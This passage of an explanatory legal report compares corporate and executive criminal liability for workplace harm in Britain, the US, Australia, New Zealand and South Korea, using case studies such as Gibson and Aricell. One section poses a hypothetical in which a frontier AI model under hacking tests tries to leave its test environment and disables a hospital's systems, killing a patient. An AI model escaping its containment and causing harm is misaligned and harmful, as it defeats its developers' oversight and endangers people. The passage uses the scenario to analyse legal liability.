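Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offence. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Chambers, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*), and section 250 came into force on 29 June (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). Section 250 replaced the 2023 rule and applies only to conduct from that date.

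The law firm Slaughter and May expects the definition of a senior manager to include some regional managers and heads of divisions (*The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). On that reading, Tesco's regional director might now count as a senior manager, but Clement, who ran one of several hundred shops, almost certainly would not. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures, and it can be guilty even when it is the victim, for example if a senior manager defrauds it. Nobody knows how broadly courts will apply the test. By May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

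Section 250 still requires one guilty person, so it does little to help convict a company when several people each made a modest mistake. The Law Commission had proposed that, for offences of negligence, courts should be able to convict a company for collective negligence even if no individual was negligent. It is also unclear how section 250 applies when a senior manager commits gross negligence manslaughter, because the 2007 Act abolished that offence for companies.

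### American and Australian alternatives

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1909, American federal courts have held a company vicariously liable for a crime that any employee, whatever their rank, commits in the course of the job while intending at least partly to benefit the company. Clement's rank would have been irrelevant under this rule, but the prosecutor must still find an employee who committed the crime. In a response to the Law Commission, Cronin notes that critics therefore consider even the American rule too narrow, since some harm comes from a bad corporate culture and not from any one person's crime.

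Some American courts have gone further by adding together what different employees know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals that a customer made by presenting several smaller cheques at once. An appeal court approved an instruction that the jury could treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, so one employee might know about the withdrawals and another about the duty to report them.

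This idea of collective knowledge remains disputed. Combining what different employees knew can show that a company had the information it needed, but not that anyone meant to break the law. In the bank's case, there was also evidence that the bank was seriously indifferent to the reporting rules, so the jury did not have to rely on collective knowledge alone. In 2010 another federal appeal court, in *United States v Science Applications International Corp*, refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

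Australian federal law allows a court to find a company's fault in its culture. According to Corporate Law and Governance (2021), prosecutors can rely on a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" a breach, or on a failure to maintain a culture that required compliance. This fits the *Herald* case well, where the evidence was of long-standing sloppiness. But "culture" is vague, which makes it hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, and Australian prosecutors have rarely used the provision. The Law Commission recommended neither the American nor the Australian model for Britain, as Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* explains.

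### Why these rules matter to individual executives

Directors can be derivatively liable only if the company committed an offence. Under the old doctrine, a company could not be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge unless someone senior enough had that knowledge. Leaders could therefore protect both the company and themselves by staying uninformed. Peters & Peters quote a criticism that the doctrine "encourages bad corporate culture".

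The 2026 reform reduces this advantage, because a division head's guilty knowledge can now make the company guilty even if the board knew nothing. But it may also encourage division heads to avoid bad news. The reform does not make directors automatically liable, because prosecutors must still prove a director's own consent, connivance or, under some statutes, neglect.

Under the American rules, a company can be guilty whatever its leaders know, which largely removes its reason to keep them ignorant. The rules do not make the leaders themselves guilty, because a court can attribute a hundred employees' knowledge to the company without showing that the chief executive knew any of it.

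### When an AI developer's knowledge is scattered

In a technical company, information can be scattered even if nobody is hiding it. Imagine a frontier developer testing how well a new model can hack. Its research team has seen the model try to leave its test environment. Its security team knows the test network has an open connection to the internet, but believes only harmless models run on it. Its product team has persuaded the testers to switch off some safeguards so they can finish before the launch. An AI agent that schedules the tests records a warning that one target looks like a real hospital, but no employee reads the warning. The model disables the hospital's systems, and a patient dies.

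| Test | Probable result for the company |
|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | Not guilty of an offence that requires knowledge, because no leader knew enough |
| Section 250 (Britain, 2026) | Guilty only if one senior manager committed the whole offence. A head of research who knew one of the facts probably did not |
| Corporate manslaughter (Britain, 2007) | Possibly guilty, if it owed the patient a duty of care and the way senior managers divided the work was a substantial part of a gross breach |
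| Vicarious liability (United States) | Not guilty unless some employee committed the offence |
| Collective knowledge (some American courts) | It knew what all three teams knew, but the prosecutor would still have to prove any intention the offence requires |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Possibly guilty, if it tolerated switching off safeguards to meet deadlines |

The outcome depends heavily on the offence. Computer-crime laws generally require someone to know that the access is unauthorised, and in this example no human does. Corporate manslaughter is a more promising charge because a jury can treat the gaps between the teams as an organisational failure, but it is not available if the hospital's patients recover.

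The AI agent in the example is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it cannot commit an offence that a court could attribute to the company. Its warning is a company record, but an unread record does not prove that anyone knew of the danger. It could help prove negligence if someone should have been reading the agent's warnings. If the company never gave anyone that job, the omission is evidence about how senior managers organised the work.

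### Tracing fault through the AI system

When no one at the top is clearly to blame, prosecutors may charge whoever was closest to the accident. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses this case to argue that courts need a better way to trace harm from an AI system back to the people and companies responsible.

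Under one proposal, the AI would not be made a legal person, because developers could then use it as a shield. A court would instead examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it was built to achieve would be evidence of what they intended. What it could predict, including any warnings in its logs, would be evidence of what they should have foreseen. Its safeguards would be evidence of whether they took reasonable care.

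The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, with an arrow for each influence of one on another, and rate each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that reproduce copyrighted material on a large scale. The arrow from the developer would be heavy if the developer had rewarded the system for gathering data quickly, ignored logged warnings about copyright and installed only a simple list of blocked sites. The arrow from the user would be light, but it would become heavy if the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access controls.

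In the hospital example, the proposal would help by treating the agent's unread warning as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm, and the disabled safeguards as evidence of carelessness. These are also the records investigators are most likely to find. For a negligence claim, this sensibly extends how courts already use a manufacturer's internal safety reports.

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is much less convincing as a way to prove intention. They describe an AI's goals as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators", but developers train a modern model rather than write its goals line by line, and it may learn to pursue something they neither wanted nor noticed. The proposal partly allows for this by treating only an explicitly harmful objective as evidence of intention, and a broad objective with foreseeable bad effects as evidence of recklessness or negligence.

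Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight may also be too broad. They suggest that a developer who trains a system on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger, so its developer could almost never call a harm unforeseeable. That would bring the proposal close to strict liability, which they say they do not want. They leave courts to set the limits.

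The paper also compares the method to collective knowledge, citing the Bank of New England case. An English court would be unlikely to accept that comparison after Southall, and American courts disagree about the collective knowledge doctrine. The graph can include individual people, but a heavy arrow from a developer does not identify an executive. To convict an executive, a prosecutor would still need ordinary evidence of what that person knew, decided or failed to check.

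Finally, a developer that keeps detailed logs creates more evidence against itself, which could tempt it to record less. Mukherjee and Chang partly address this problem by treating a failure to test for dangerous behaviour as evidence of carelessness, and thorough testing as a defence. Courts could also treat missing logs as evidence of carelessness, but that would work best if developers already had a legal duty to keep logs.

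## What must officers do in Australia and New Zealand before anything goes wrong?

In Australia and New Zealand, officers must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to see that the company meets its safety duties. Failing to do so is an offence even if nobody is hurt. Under section 37, a British prosecutor must prove that the company committed an offence, whereas an Australian or New Zealand prosecutor can base the case on what the officer did or failed to do.

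The duty comes from section 27 of a model Work Health and Safety Act, which the national policy body Safe Work Australia produced in 2011 for parliaments to copy. The federal parliament, the two main territories and every state except Victoria have adopted it. Victoria kept its own 2004 Act.

New Zealand borrowed the duty in 2015, after the Pike River coal mine disaster killed 29 men in 2010. Its previous law made officers guilty only if they had directed, authorised, agreed to, acquiesced in or taken part in the company's failure. That rule resembled section 37 but did not cover neglect, so it was of little use against a director who stayed out of safety matters altogether. Justice Gault (2026) recounted in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* that the royal commission on the disaster thought the rule unsuitable for making a company's leaders play their part in managing safety.

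### Who owes the duty

Australia's definition of an officer covers directors and others who help make major decisions, company secretaries, and anyone who can significantly affect the company's finances. According to Safe Work Australia's *The Health and Safety Duty of an Officer*, a finance chief or company lawyer may count if they join the discussion when the board makes decisions, but may not if they only give advice. Making decisions about safety does not by itself make a safety manager an officer. The head of a large division may be one, depending on the division's share of the company's revenue and staff and whether it sets its own strategy. New Zealand's definition covers directors and anyone with significant influence over management, and gives a chief executive as its example.

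Each officer owes the duty personally. Safe Work Australia's guide states that a prosecutor may charge an officer even if no court has convicted the company, and that the officer's failure need not be tied to any breach by the company.

Prosecutors also don't have to wait for an accident. In one New South Wales case, an inspector saw two roofers working without harnesses beside incomplete scaffolding, where they could have fallen about 6.2 metres. The regulator prosecuted both the company, SSE Roofing, and its sole director, Simon Semaan, who had not checked that anyone was applying the safety systems (Mondaq's *Keeping an eye on safety can help to avoid a costly fall*).

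Officers owe a less demanding duty than the general safety duty their companies owe. An officer must exercise the care, diligence and skill of a reasonable officer in the same position, which mostly means having a sound safety system and making sure people follow it. The prosecutor must prove the officer's failure beyond reasonable doubt. Some earlier Australian statutes put the burden of proof on the officer, much as British law still puts it on the employer.

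### The six steps

Section 27(5) lists six things an officer must take reasonable steps to do, and New Zealand's section 44 has an almost identical list. Suppose someone is a director of a company that stores grain in silos, where workers can suffocate under the grain and the dust can explode.

1. Keep knowledge of safety up to date. The director learns what the Act requires, reads the official codes of practice that apply to silos and finds out how other grain companies keep people out of them. A course taken ten years ago won't do.
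2. Understand the business and its hazards. The director visits at harvest time, asks why anyone ever has to climb into a silo, and gets an engineer to explain how dust ignites. A general understanding is enough.
3. See that the company has, and uses, the right resources and processes. The director approves the money for a tool that breaks up blocked grain from outside. If the harvest schedule leaves no time to use it, the director changes the schedule.
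4. See that information about incidents, hazards and risks arrives and gets a timely response. The director asks for near misses as well as injuries, and for a list of the reports nobody has dealt with. If the same silo has blocked three times, the director asks what the company is doing about it.
5. See that the company has, and follows, processes for meeting its legal duties. These include reporting serious incidents to the regulator, consulting and training workers, holding the right licences and obeying inspectors' notices.
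6. Verify the previous three. The director has an auditor watch a night shift and compare what the workers do with the written procedure. A manager's word that everything is fine is not verification.

How much an officer can reasonably be expected to do depends on their role and influence. The Australian list is also open-ended. For example, Safe Work Australia says officers would breach the duty if they knew a contractor had serious safety problems and did nothing, even though the list doesn't mention contractors.

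The guide also recommends keeping a written register of major decisions that records the reasons for each and who took part. Such a register could protect directors more than workers, which is a common concern in research on safety paperwork.

### Offences and maximum fines

The model Act grades offences by the officer's fault and the danger created. The fines below, in Australian dollars, come from Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026) and, for companies under federal law, Comcare's *Increased WHS Act monetary penalties for 2026–27* (2026).

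| Category | What the prosecutor must prove | Officer, New South Wales | Officer, Queensland | Company, federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gross negligence or recklessness that exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury | $2,413,809 | $600,000 | $17.72 million |
| 2 | A failure that exposed someone to that risk | $465,433 | $300,000 | $2.47 million |
| 3 | A failure to comply with the duty | $155,829 | $100,000 | $827,000 |

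An officer can also go to prison for a category 1 offence. Western Australia limits that category to conduct that caused death or serious injury. In New Zealand, an officer whose failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can be fined up to NZ$300,000, a fifth of the company's maximum.

A company and its officer can be guilty of different categories of offence over the same accident. Hamilton Locke's *Bad things come in threes* describes a New South Wales mining company whose worker slipped while investigating a blockage and was partly buried by falling material. The company was guilty of a category 1 offence, but its managing director was charged with a category 2 offence.

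Australian officers usually have to pay these fines themselves. Victoria and most places that adopted the model Act make it an offence to insure or reimburse someone for a safety fine, although Safe Work Australia lists no such offence in Tasmania or the Northern Territory. British law only partly prevents such insurance and reimbursement, and Delaware law does little to prevent either.

### The chief executive of Ports of Auckland

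Tony Gibson ran Ports of Auckland, New Zealand's largest import port, from 2011 to 2021. The company had about 650 employees, including ten full-time safety staff. Its rules barred anyone from coming within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane.

In the early hours of 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, aged 31, was securing containers on a ship. The foreman had allowed him and a workmate into an area next to where a crane was unloading. The crane operator did not know they were there and could not see them on his cameras. As he lifted two containers, a lock that should have been open pulled up the corner of a third. The third container broke loose and crushed Kalati.

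The company pleaded guilty to two charges. According to Russell McVeagh's *Gibson v Maritime NZ*, it was fined NZ$561,000 and had to pay NZ$90,000 in costs. The shipping regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also charged Gibson. Its case against him concerned only two of the six steps, resources and verification, as they applied to one danger in one part of the business.

The trial judge accepted that Gibson was a conscientious chief executive. Simpson Grierson's *High Court upholds Gibson conviction* reports that he had enlarged the safety team, introduced an initiative called PortSafe, set up a safety steering committee and brought in outside auditors.

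The judge nevertheless found important failures in the port's system. The rule about cranes appeared on the forms used to assess trainees but not in their training manuals. Workers cut corners, particularly on the night shift, and monitoring was too weak to detect this. Gibson had reason to suspect these problems. A driver had died at the port in 2018, and Gibson knew that the company had trouble monitoring the night shift and was slow to act on recommendations for better reporting. He had considered new technology that would make safety depend less on workers' behaviour, but not other physical controls. The judge held that a chief executive must make sure that the information he receives reflects what workers are actually doing.

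After a seven-week trial, Judge Bonnar (2024) found Gibson guilty on these points in *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson*, but acquitted him over a change to supervision during the pandemic. In February 2025 the judge fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs.

On appeal, Gibson's lawyer argued that the trial court had treated Gibson as a proxy for the company and judged him against best practice. He also complained that the prosecution's main expert had reviewed documents without interviewing staff. None of the ten managers who reported directly to Gibson had given evidence. Justice Gault dismissed the appeal on 31 March 2026. He held that reasonable steps need not be perfect or match best practice, but that acting reasonably for the most part does not excuse a lapse elsewhere. An officer may rely on subordinates if it is reasonable to do so, but may not assume that all is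 well because nobody has said otherwise. He described the starting point for the fine as stern but within the proper range.

The complaint that Gibson was treated as a proxy for the port has some force, because the trial judge began his analysis with the port's own failures. But the judge also said that a company can breach its duty even when its officer has done everything reasonable, and he relied on warnings that Gibson himself had received. It was enough that Gibson's failure had made the port materially more likely to breach its duty, and the judge did not have to find that better monitoring would have saved Kalati.

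The judge who found Gibson guilty noted that he was not a remote chief executive and knew the risks personally. This could encourage other executives to be less hands-on. Justice Gault tried to remove that incentive by ruling that a hands-on chief executive should not face a higher standard than a distant one. He added that the regulator could have charged members of the board. But a hands-on executive will usually still leave more evidence of what they knew.

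The law firm Anderson Lloyd, in *Gibson* (2026), reads the judgment as requiring officers to receive enough information to know whether workers understand the most important controls and whether those controls work in practice. Officers could not learn this from a monthly count of injuries. The judgment doesn't require a chief executive to patrol the wharf.

### The director of Miller Logistics

Miller Logistics, a freight company, had depots across New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. On 4 November 2020, a forklift hit and seriously injured a truck driver from another firm who was helping to load a truck at one of the depots. The regulator, SafeWork NSW, had already issued the company three improvement notices in three years over weak management controls at its depots (South Australian Business Chamber's *WHS uniform laws lead to important precedent case*).

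The depot's only precaution was a rule that people stay three metres from moving machinery. According to the Health and Safety Handbook, the company enforced it loosely and could have marked a loading zone or put up barriers. SafeWork NSW charged the company and its sole director, Mitchell Doble. In March 2024, Judge Russell convicted the company but acquitted Doble.

Doble's defence succeeded largely because of what he had done before the accident. He had kept careful records, regularly reviewed the company's safety policies and engaged a safety manager, which helped to show that he took his duty seriously (L&E Global, 2025). According to Safety Action's *Director Acquitted of Forklift Breach*, the judge also accepted that directors do not have to do everything the company must do. The missing barriers proved the company's offence without showing that Doble had neglected the system for managing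 safety.

The two cases had much in common despite their different results. Each company relied on a rule that workers keep their distance from machinery, and failed to enforce it. Each had received earlier warnings, and each leader had hired safety staff and taken an interest in their work. Justice Gault quoted with approval the legal test that the judge in Doble's case had endorsed. The best explanation for the different results is that the prosecution proved Gibson had failed to close particular gaps that he knew about or should have known about. But the test depends on what a reasonable officer would have done in the circumstances, and another judge might have reached a different conclusion.

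A Queensland court also acquitted a former company director in 2024, in what was believed to be the state's first contested case of this kind. Trent Forno, a lawyer whose firm acted for the defendant, sees the decision as some comfort for officers who delegate safety to qualified and experienced employees, provided they still oversee the system (*Officer acquitted of alleged breach of WHS due diligence duty*, 2024).

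### Industrial manslaughter

Industrial manslaughter, unlike a breach of the due diligence duty, requires a death. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* recommends a maximum of 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $18 million for a company.

Industrial manslaughter requires more than ordinary carelessness. In Victoria, which calls the offence workplace manslaughter, the conduct must fall far short of what a reasonable person would have done and involve a high risk of death or serious injury. Queensland's statute refers only to negligence, but the standard in the first jury trial of an individual was negligence "of a gross kind", according to Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors' *First jury conviction against an individual for industrial manslaughter in Australia*.

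The offence can apply to companies, to people who run a business in their own name, and to officers. The maximum fine for a company is $10 million in Queensland and Western Australia, $20 million in New South Wales and about $20.9 million in Victoria. Individuals mainly face prison. Safe Work Australia lists a maximum fine for them only in Western Australia, where it is $5 million.

Queensland secured Australia's first conviction in June 2020. An unlicensed driver at Brisbane Auto Recycling, a wrecking yard with no documented safety systems, had reversed a forklift and crushed a worker against a truck. The company pleaded guilty and was fined $3 million. Its two directors pleaded guilty to the lesser category 1 offence, and the judge gave each a wholly suspended ten-month prison sentence. The state's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2020) said the directors had known for a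 long time that their workers were at risk and had consciously disregarded the risk.

The first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland was Jeffrey Owen, who repaired electrical equipment in Gympie. In July 2019 he used a forklift to unload a generator that was too heavy for it, and the generator fell on a friend who was helping him and killed him. Owen had no forklift licence, and he had carried on after it became clear that the forklift could not handle the load. In March 2022 a jury found him guilty, and he was sentenced to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months (Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor). Hall & Wilcox's *Industrial manslaughter conviction* notes that the jury accepted that the friend counted as a worker, although he was a volunteer. Owen was charged as the owner of the business, so the case did not test who else in a company could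 be liable for the offence.

In February 2024, a stonemasonry company, LH Holding Management, became the first to be convicted of workplace manslaughter in Victoria. Its sole director, Laith Hanna, had driven a forklift with a raised load on a sloping driveway in October 2021. The forklift tipped over and killed Michael Tsahrelias, a 25-year-old subcontractor. Both the company and Hanna pleaded guilty. The judge fined the company $1.3 million, and in April 2025 the appeal court raised this to $3 million (WorkSafe Victoria's *Workplace manslaughter fine more than doubled to $3 million on appeal* (2025)). One of the appeal judges thought the original fine adequate.

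Hanna received a two-year community order with 200 hours of unpaid work. The prosecution argued that this was far too light, but the appeal court found the sentence lenient but within the sentencing judge's discretion, Neos Kosmos reported. His liability was derivative, because he admitted that his failure to take reasonable care as an officer had caused the company's offence. Victoria's law is closer to neglect under section 37 than to the due diligence duty.

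Of the four people sentenced in these cases, only Owen had to serve time in prison. He and Hanna were each driving the forklift, and the Brisbane directors knew how dangerous their yard was. None of the cases shows whether prosecutors could use industrial manslaughter laws against an executive several levels above the accident.

### Convictions at large companies

According to Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025), Gibson became the first officer of a large New Zealand company to be convicted of breaching the due diligence duty in 2024. New Zealand had adopted the duty nine years earlier. An equivalent count for Australia is harder to find, partly because accounts of cases often omit the company's size. Semaan, Doble and Hanna were all sole directors, so the Australian cases resemble the British ones, in which most convicted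 directors also seem to come from small firms.

This supports the due diligence duty less strongly than its design would suggest. The duty requires officers to seek out information without waiting for a warning, so it avoids the main obstacle to prosecuting leaders of large companies under section 37. But prosecutors seem to have used it mainly against directors who were close to the work. Gibson's case shows that they can win against the head of a large organisation, but the trial took seven weeks and the appeal ruling came more than five years after the death.

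### New Zealand narrows the duty

New Zealand's parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act on 1 July 2026, three months after Gibson lost his appeal. Most of it takes effect on 1 April 2027, although DLA Piper's *New Zealand enacts significant health and safety reforms* warned there could be more political debate before then.

Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* describes two changes the Act makes to the officer's duty. First, the duty will cover only an officer's governance role. A builder who owns a company and also drives its digger will owe the officer's duty when deciding how to run the company, but not when digging. Second, a defined set of due diligence obligations will replace the open-ended list of examples in the 2015 Act. The firm expects little change for directors of large organisations, but possibly a significant change for owners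 who do several jobs.

The amendments also direct companies towards "critical risks", meaning those that can cause death, serious injury or illness. The government complained that companies' general duties were too broad, and said in the explanatory note to the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill that they had led to confusion and over-compliance. More than 1,000 people took part in a consultation in 2024, and *Health and safety reform*, by MBIE, the ministry responsible, reports that a major theme was that businesses did not know what they had to do.

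RNZ's *'Confusing': Proposed health and safety law changes will not make workers safer* (2026) reported critics' replies that the changes would not make workers any safer and could create more confusion. The consultation is good evidence that businesses felt unsure what the law required, but much weaker evidence that they were doing too much, since an unsure firm may just as easily do too little.

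A closed list should make it easier for officers to know when they have done enough, but it gives courts less room to deal with failures it doesn't cover. Governance may also be hard to separate from other work. Justice Gault found no clear line between governing and managing in a chief executive's job, and future defendants will have good reason to argue that a failure was one of management.

Gibson might well have been convicted under the new law too. A falling container is clearly a critical risk, and making sure the board and senior managers know what happens on the night shift seems to count as governance. But his lawyers would probably have argued that keeping workers away from a crane was the job of the managers on the wharf.

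## What happened when South Korea made chief executives criminally liable for deaths at work?

South Korean courts have convicted dozens of company heads under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, but they have suspended about nine in ten of the prison terms. Deaths at work have fallen since the Act took effect, but the pattern of the decline does not clearly show that the Act caused it. Like Australia and New Zealand, South Korea places a safety duty on the person in charge, but a breach is an offence under this Act only if it leads to death or serious injuries or illness.

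### The duty and the penalty

The Act applies to a company's "responsible managing officer". The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), defines this as someone who represents the business and has general authority over it, or someone who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". That person must run a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, comply with officials' orders, and take the managerial steps needed to obey other safety laws.

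If a breach leads to a death, the judge can sentence the executive to at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The judge can also suspend the prison term. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won unless it supervised the work with due care. Unlike industrial manslaughter in Australia, the offence does not require gross negligence.

The Act first covered companies with 50 or more employees. Smaller companies, and construction projects worth less than 5 billion won, had until January 2024 to comply. About 837,000 small businesses came under the Act then, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). Companies with fewer than five employees remain exempt. A company must protect its contractors' workers wherever it actually controls the workplace, so a large manufacturer cannot avoid the duty by hiring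 a small firm for dangerous jobs.

A separate chapter covers deaths among the public from defective products, public facilities and vehicles. It defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, so it probably would not cover an AI model that customers use over the internet.

The first company that prosecutors charged under the Act was Doosung Industrial, where workers had inhaled a toxic solvent and developed hepatitis. The company challenged the Act as unconstitutional. On 3 November 2023 a court held that the Act was neither too vague nor excessive and did not breach the principle of equality, according to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions' *Opinion Opposing a Longer Exemption for Small Workplaces* (2023). HRD's *Negligence of Responsible Management Party led to industrial accident* reports that the company's head received a one-year suspended sentence.

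### Can a chief executive pass the liability to a safety chief?

The second half of the definition seemed to let chief executives avoid liability by appointing a safety chief as the responsible officer. In November 2021, the government said that having a safety representative would not exempt the chief executive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presentation of 9 Mandatory Requirements*. Participants at an academic conference on the Act still disagreed about who should be liable. With no precedents to follow, lawyers advised companies to create dedicated safety departments, Asia Business Daily reported.

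On 20 October 2026, the Supreme Court set out its first test for which executives are liable. Choi Ki-chul (2026), in *Supreme Court Confirms Four-Year Term for Aricell Head Park Soon-kwan*, reports that the court looked at actual power rather than job titles. The head of the business is whoever has the final say over its organisation, staffing and budget. A safety chief can be the responsible officer only if the head has delegated comparable authority over all safety work, including the final say over the people and money allotted to it. If nobody holds that authority, the head alone is liable. Even if a safety chief does hold it, the head remains liable for matters the safety chief cannot decide alone, which probably include the size of the safety budget.

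A company can therefore move some of the liability from its chief executive to a safety chief, but only if the chief executive also hands over control. A safety chief who needs permission to buy gas detectors would probably not qualify. Courts will consider how far the chief executive instructs, supervises and approves the safety chief's work, which gives an executive who fears prosecution a reason to stay out of it. Justice Gault tried to remove a similar incentive in New Zealand.

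Prosecutors have struggled to hold the owners of business groups liable. A quarry belonging to the Sampyo group collapsed two days after the Act took effect, killing three people. In February 2026 a court acquitted the group's chairman, Jeong Do-won, although it accepted that he had attended regular briefings and sometimes took direct reports or gave instructions (Asia Business Daily's *Court: "The person responsible is the CEO"*). Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* describes a wider trend of judges asking prosecutors to show how an executive's specific orders or use of authority led to the accident.

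Courts sometimes acquit chief executives but convict their subordinates. In one case, a mechanic at an air cargo company in Incheon died after becoming trapped between a towing tractor's wheel and body. The court acquitted the chief executive but gave the safety manager and a team leader suspended sentences under older laws, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Company Head Cleared after Worker Dies Inspecting Tow Tractor* (2026).

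### The Aricell battery factory

On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at Aricell's factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The fire killed 23 workers and injured nine. Seventeen of the dead were Chinese and one was from Laos, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026).

Prosecutors found that the company had ignored repeated warnings. Choi Ki-chul recounts that the company's batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and that it had carried out no risk assessment since 2023. Another battery exploded two days before the fire. The company stacked the others made at the same time in the workshop, when it should have isolated and tested them. The workshop had no heat detectors, gas detectors or partition walls.

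In September 2025 the Suwon District Court sentenced Arisel's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison, the heaviest sentence under the Act. The court called the factory fire a forewarned disaster (Asia Business Daily's *Arisel CEO Sentenced to 15 Years in First Trial for Factory Fire*). Park's son, who ran operations, also received 15 years. The judges reasoned that Park's failures had led the site's managers to neglect their own duties, and that this neglect had led to the deaths.

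In April 2026, the appeal court cut Park's sentence to four years and his son's to seven. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the court found too little evidence that Park had meant to evade liability under the Act. The court also took account of a settlement with the victims' families, according to The Star's *South Korean court cuts jail time for battery CEO over deadly plant fire* (2026). It acquitted Park of charges over emergency exits, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). Park had set no criteria for assessing the manager responsible for safety, but the court found no proof that this had contributed to the fire. It still held Park responsible for the lack of a suitable procedure for finding hazards, a prevention budget and an emergency manual.

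In October the Supreme Court upheld both prison terms and the company's 800 million won fine. Aricell had argued that it had risk-assessment rules and a plan, but the court held that these did not count as a procedure for finding hazards because they did not specifically address the danger of fire and explosion from lithium.

*Union Federations Condemn Final Four-Year Term for Aricell Head* (Choi Yong-rak, 2026) reports that South Korea's two main union federations called the ruling a wrong judicial signal. Four years is short for 23 deaths, but it is longer than some earlier prison terms under the Act. The head of Hankook Steel got one year after a 1.2-tonne heat shield crushed a worker (Asia Business Daily, *The CEO of Hankook Steel, First to Receive Prison Sentence*), and a former head of Samkang S&C got two years (Asia Business Daily, *Former Samkang S&C CEO Sentenced to Two Years in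 Prison in Appeal*). The Act extended liability to Park himself. His son received a longer term, although the case against him relied mainly on offences that predate the Act, including negligence causing death.

### Investigations, convictions and sentences

Most cases have moved slowly. By July 2023, more than 300 cases had led to 21 prosecutions. Unions complained that none involved a large conglomerate or a public body (Cho (2023), in *Serious Accidents Punishment Act, a Year and a Half On*). In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, found that 917 of 1,252 cases were still under investigation. It put the acquittal rate at 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for criminal cases in general, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*.

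*Nine in Ten Get Suspended Sentences Even When Serious Accidents Kill* (Jang, 2026) reports the outcomes up to June 2026, based on data released by the courts and the labour ministry.

| Outcome | All defendants after a first trial, including companies | Responsible officers whose sentences are final |
|---|---|---|
| Prison, to be served | 9 | 3 |
| Prison, suspended | 98 | 77 |
| Fine | 75 | Not given |
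| Acquittal | 16 | Not given |
| Other or not stated | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 228 | 85 |

Many of the fines presumably fell on companies, which cannot go to prison. In cases with final judgments, companies paid an average of 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum fine. Only five of 16 district courts had sent anyone to prison. The court in Daegu imposed 18 prison terms and suspended them all. Appeals rarely changed the result.

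Final sentences for 80 of the 85 officers included a prison term, served or suspended. In Britain, nine of the 23 directors and managers convicted under section 37 in 2018–19 received one. These figures suggest that a convicted executive is more likely to receive a prison term in Korea than in Britain, though still unlikely to serve it. They do not prove that Korean judges are harsher, because the British figures include cases in which nobody died.

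That may change, because in September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines with a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident and a maximum of 15 years in aggravated cases. The commission has not set a date for adopting them.

The published totals do not separate large companies from small ones. The final cases now include some bigger businesses, such as Young Poong's Seokpo smelter, which the labour ministry named in October 2026 (Yang 2026, *Ministry Names 37 Serious-Accident Workplaces*). But this does not mean that the heads of large groups face the same risk as owners who run a factory themselves.

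### What companies did

The first reports described a rush to create records. In March 2022, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described safety staff preparing papers to protect their chief executives. One person it quoted said that everyone was looking for loopholes and nothing was really changing. Law firms soon ran seminars on how to respond to an accident. Asia Business Daily's *Even with Family Agreement, 'If Like This' Imprisonment Possible* covered one by Taepyungyang. These accounts are good evidence of what worried companies at the start, but they give little information about how common the behaviour was or whether it lasted.

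Later reporting is more encouraging. *Safety Budgets Grow Faster than R&D as CEO Penalties Rise* (Edaily, June 2026) reported that companies' safety budgets had grown faster than their research spending. It said many companies had spent more on legal defence and compensation than on prevention, but had begun to invest earlier as the legal costs of accidents rose. Spending is better evidence than a new policy document, although a safety budget can also pay for consultants and paperwork.

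Some lawyers now advise companies to carry out the safety measures in their documents. The law firm Daeryun tells clients that courts acquitted defendants who could prove they had done so, and advises them to keep records of risk assessments. Daeryun has an interest in selling such advice, but the advice is consistent with the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Aricell case.

### What happened to deaths

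Fatal accidents were becoming less common long before the Act. Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022) reports that deaths fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. The table combines Kang's figures with ministry figures reported in Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Accident Deaths 1000→500* and in Kyunghyang Shinmun.

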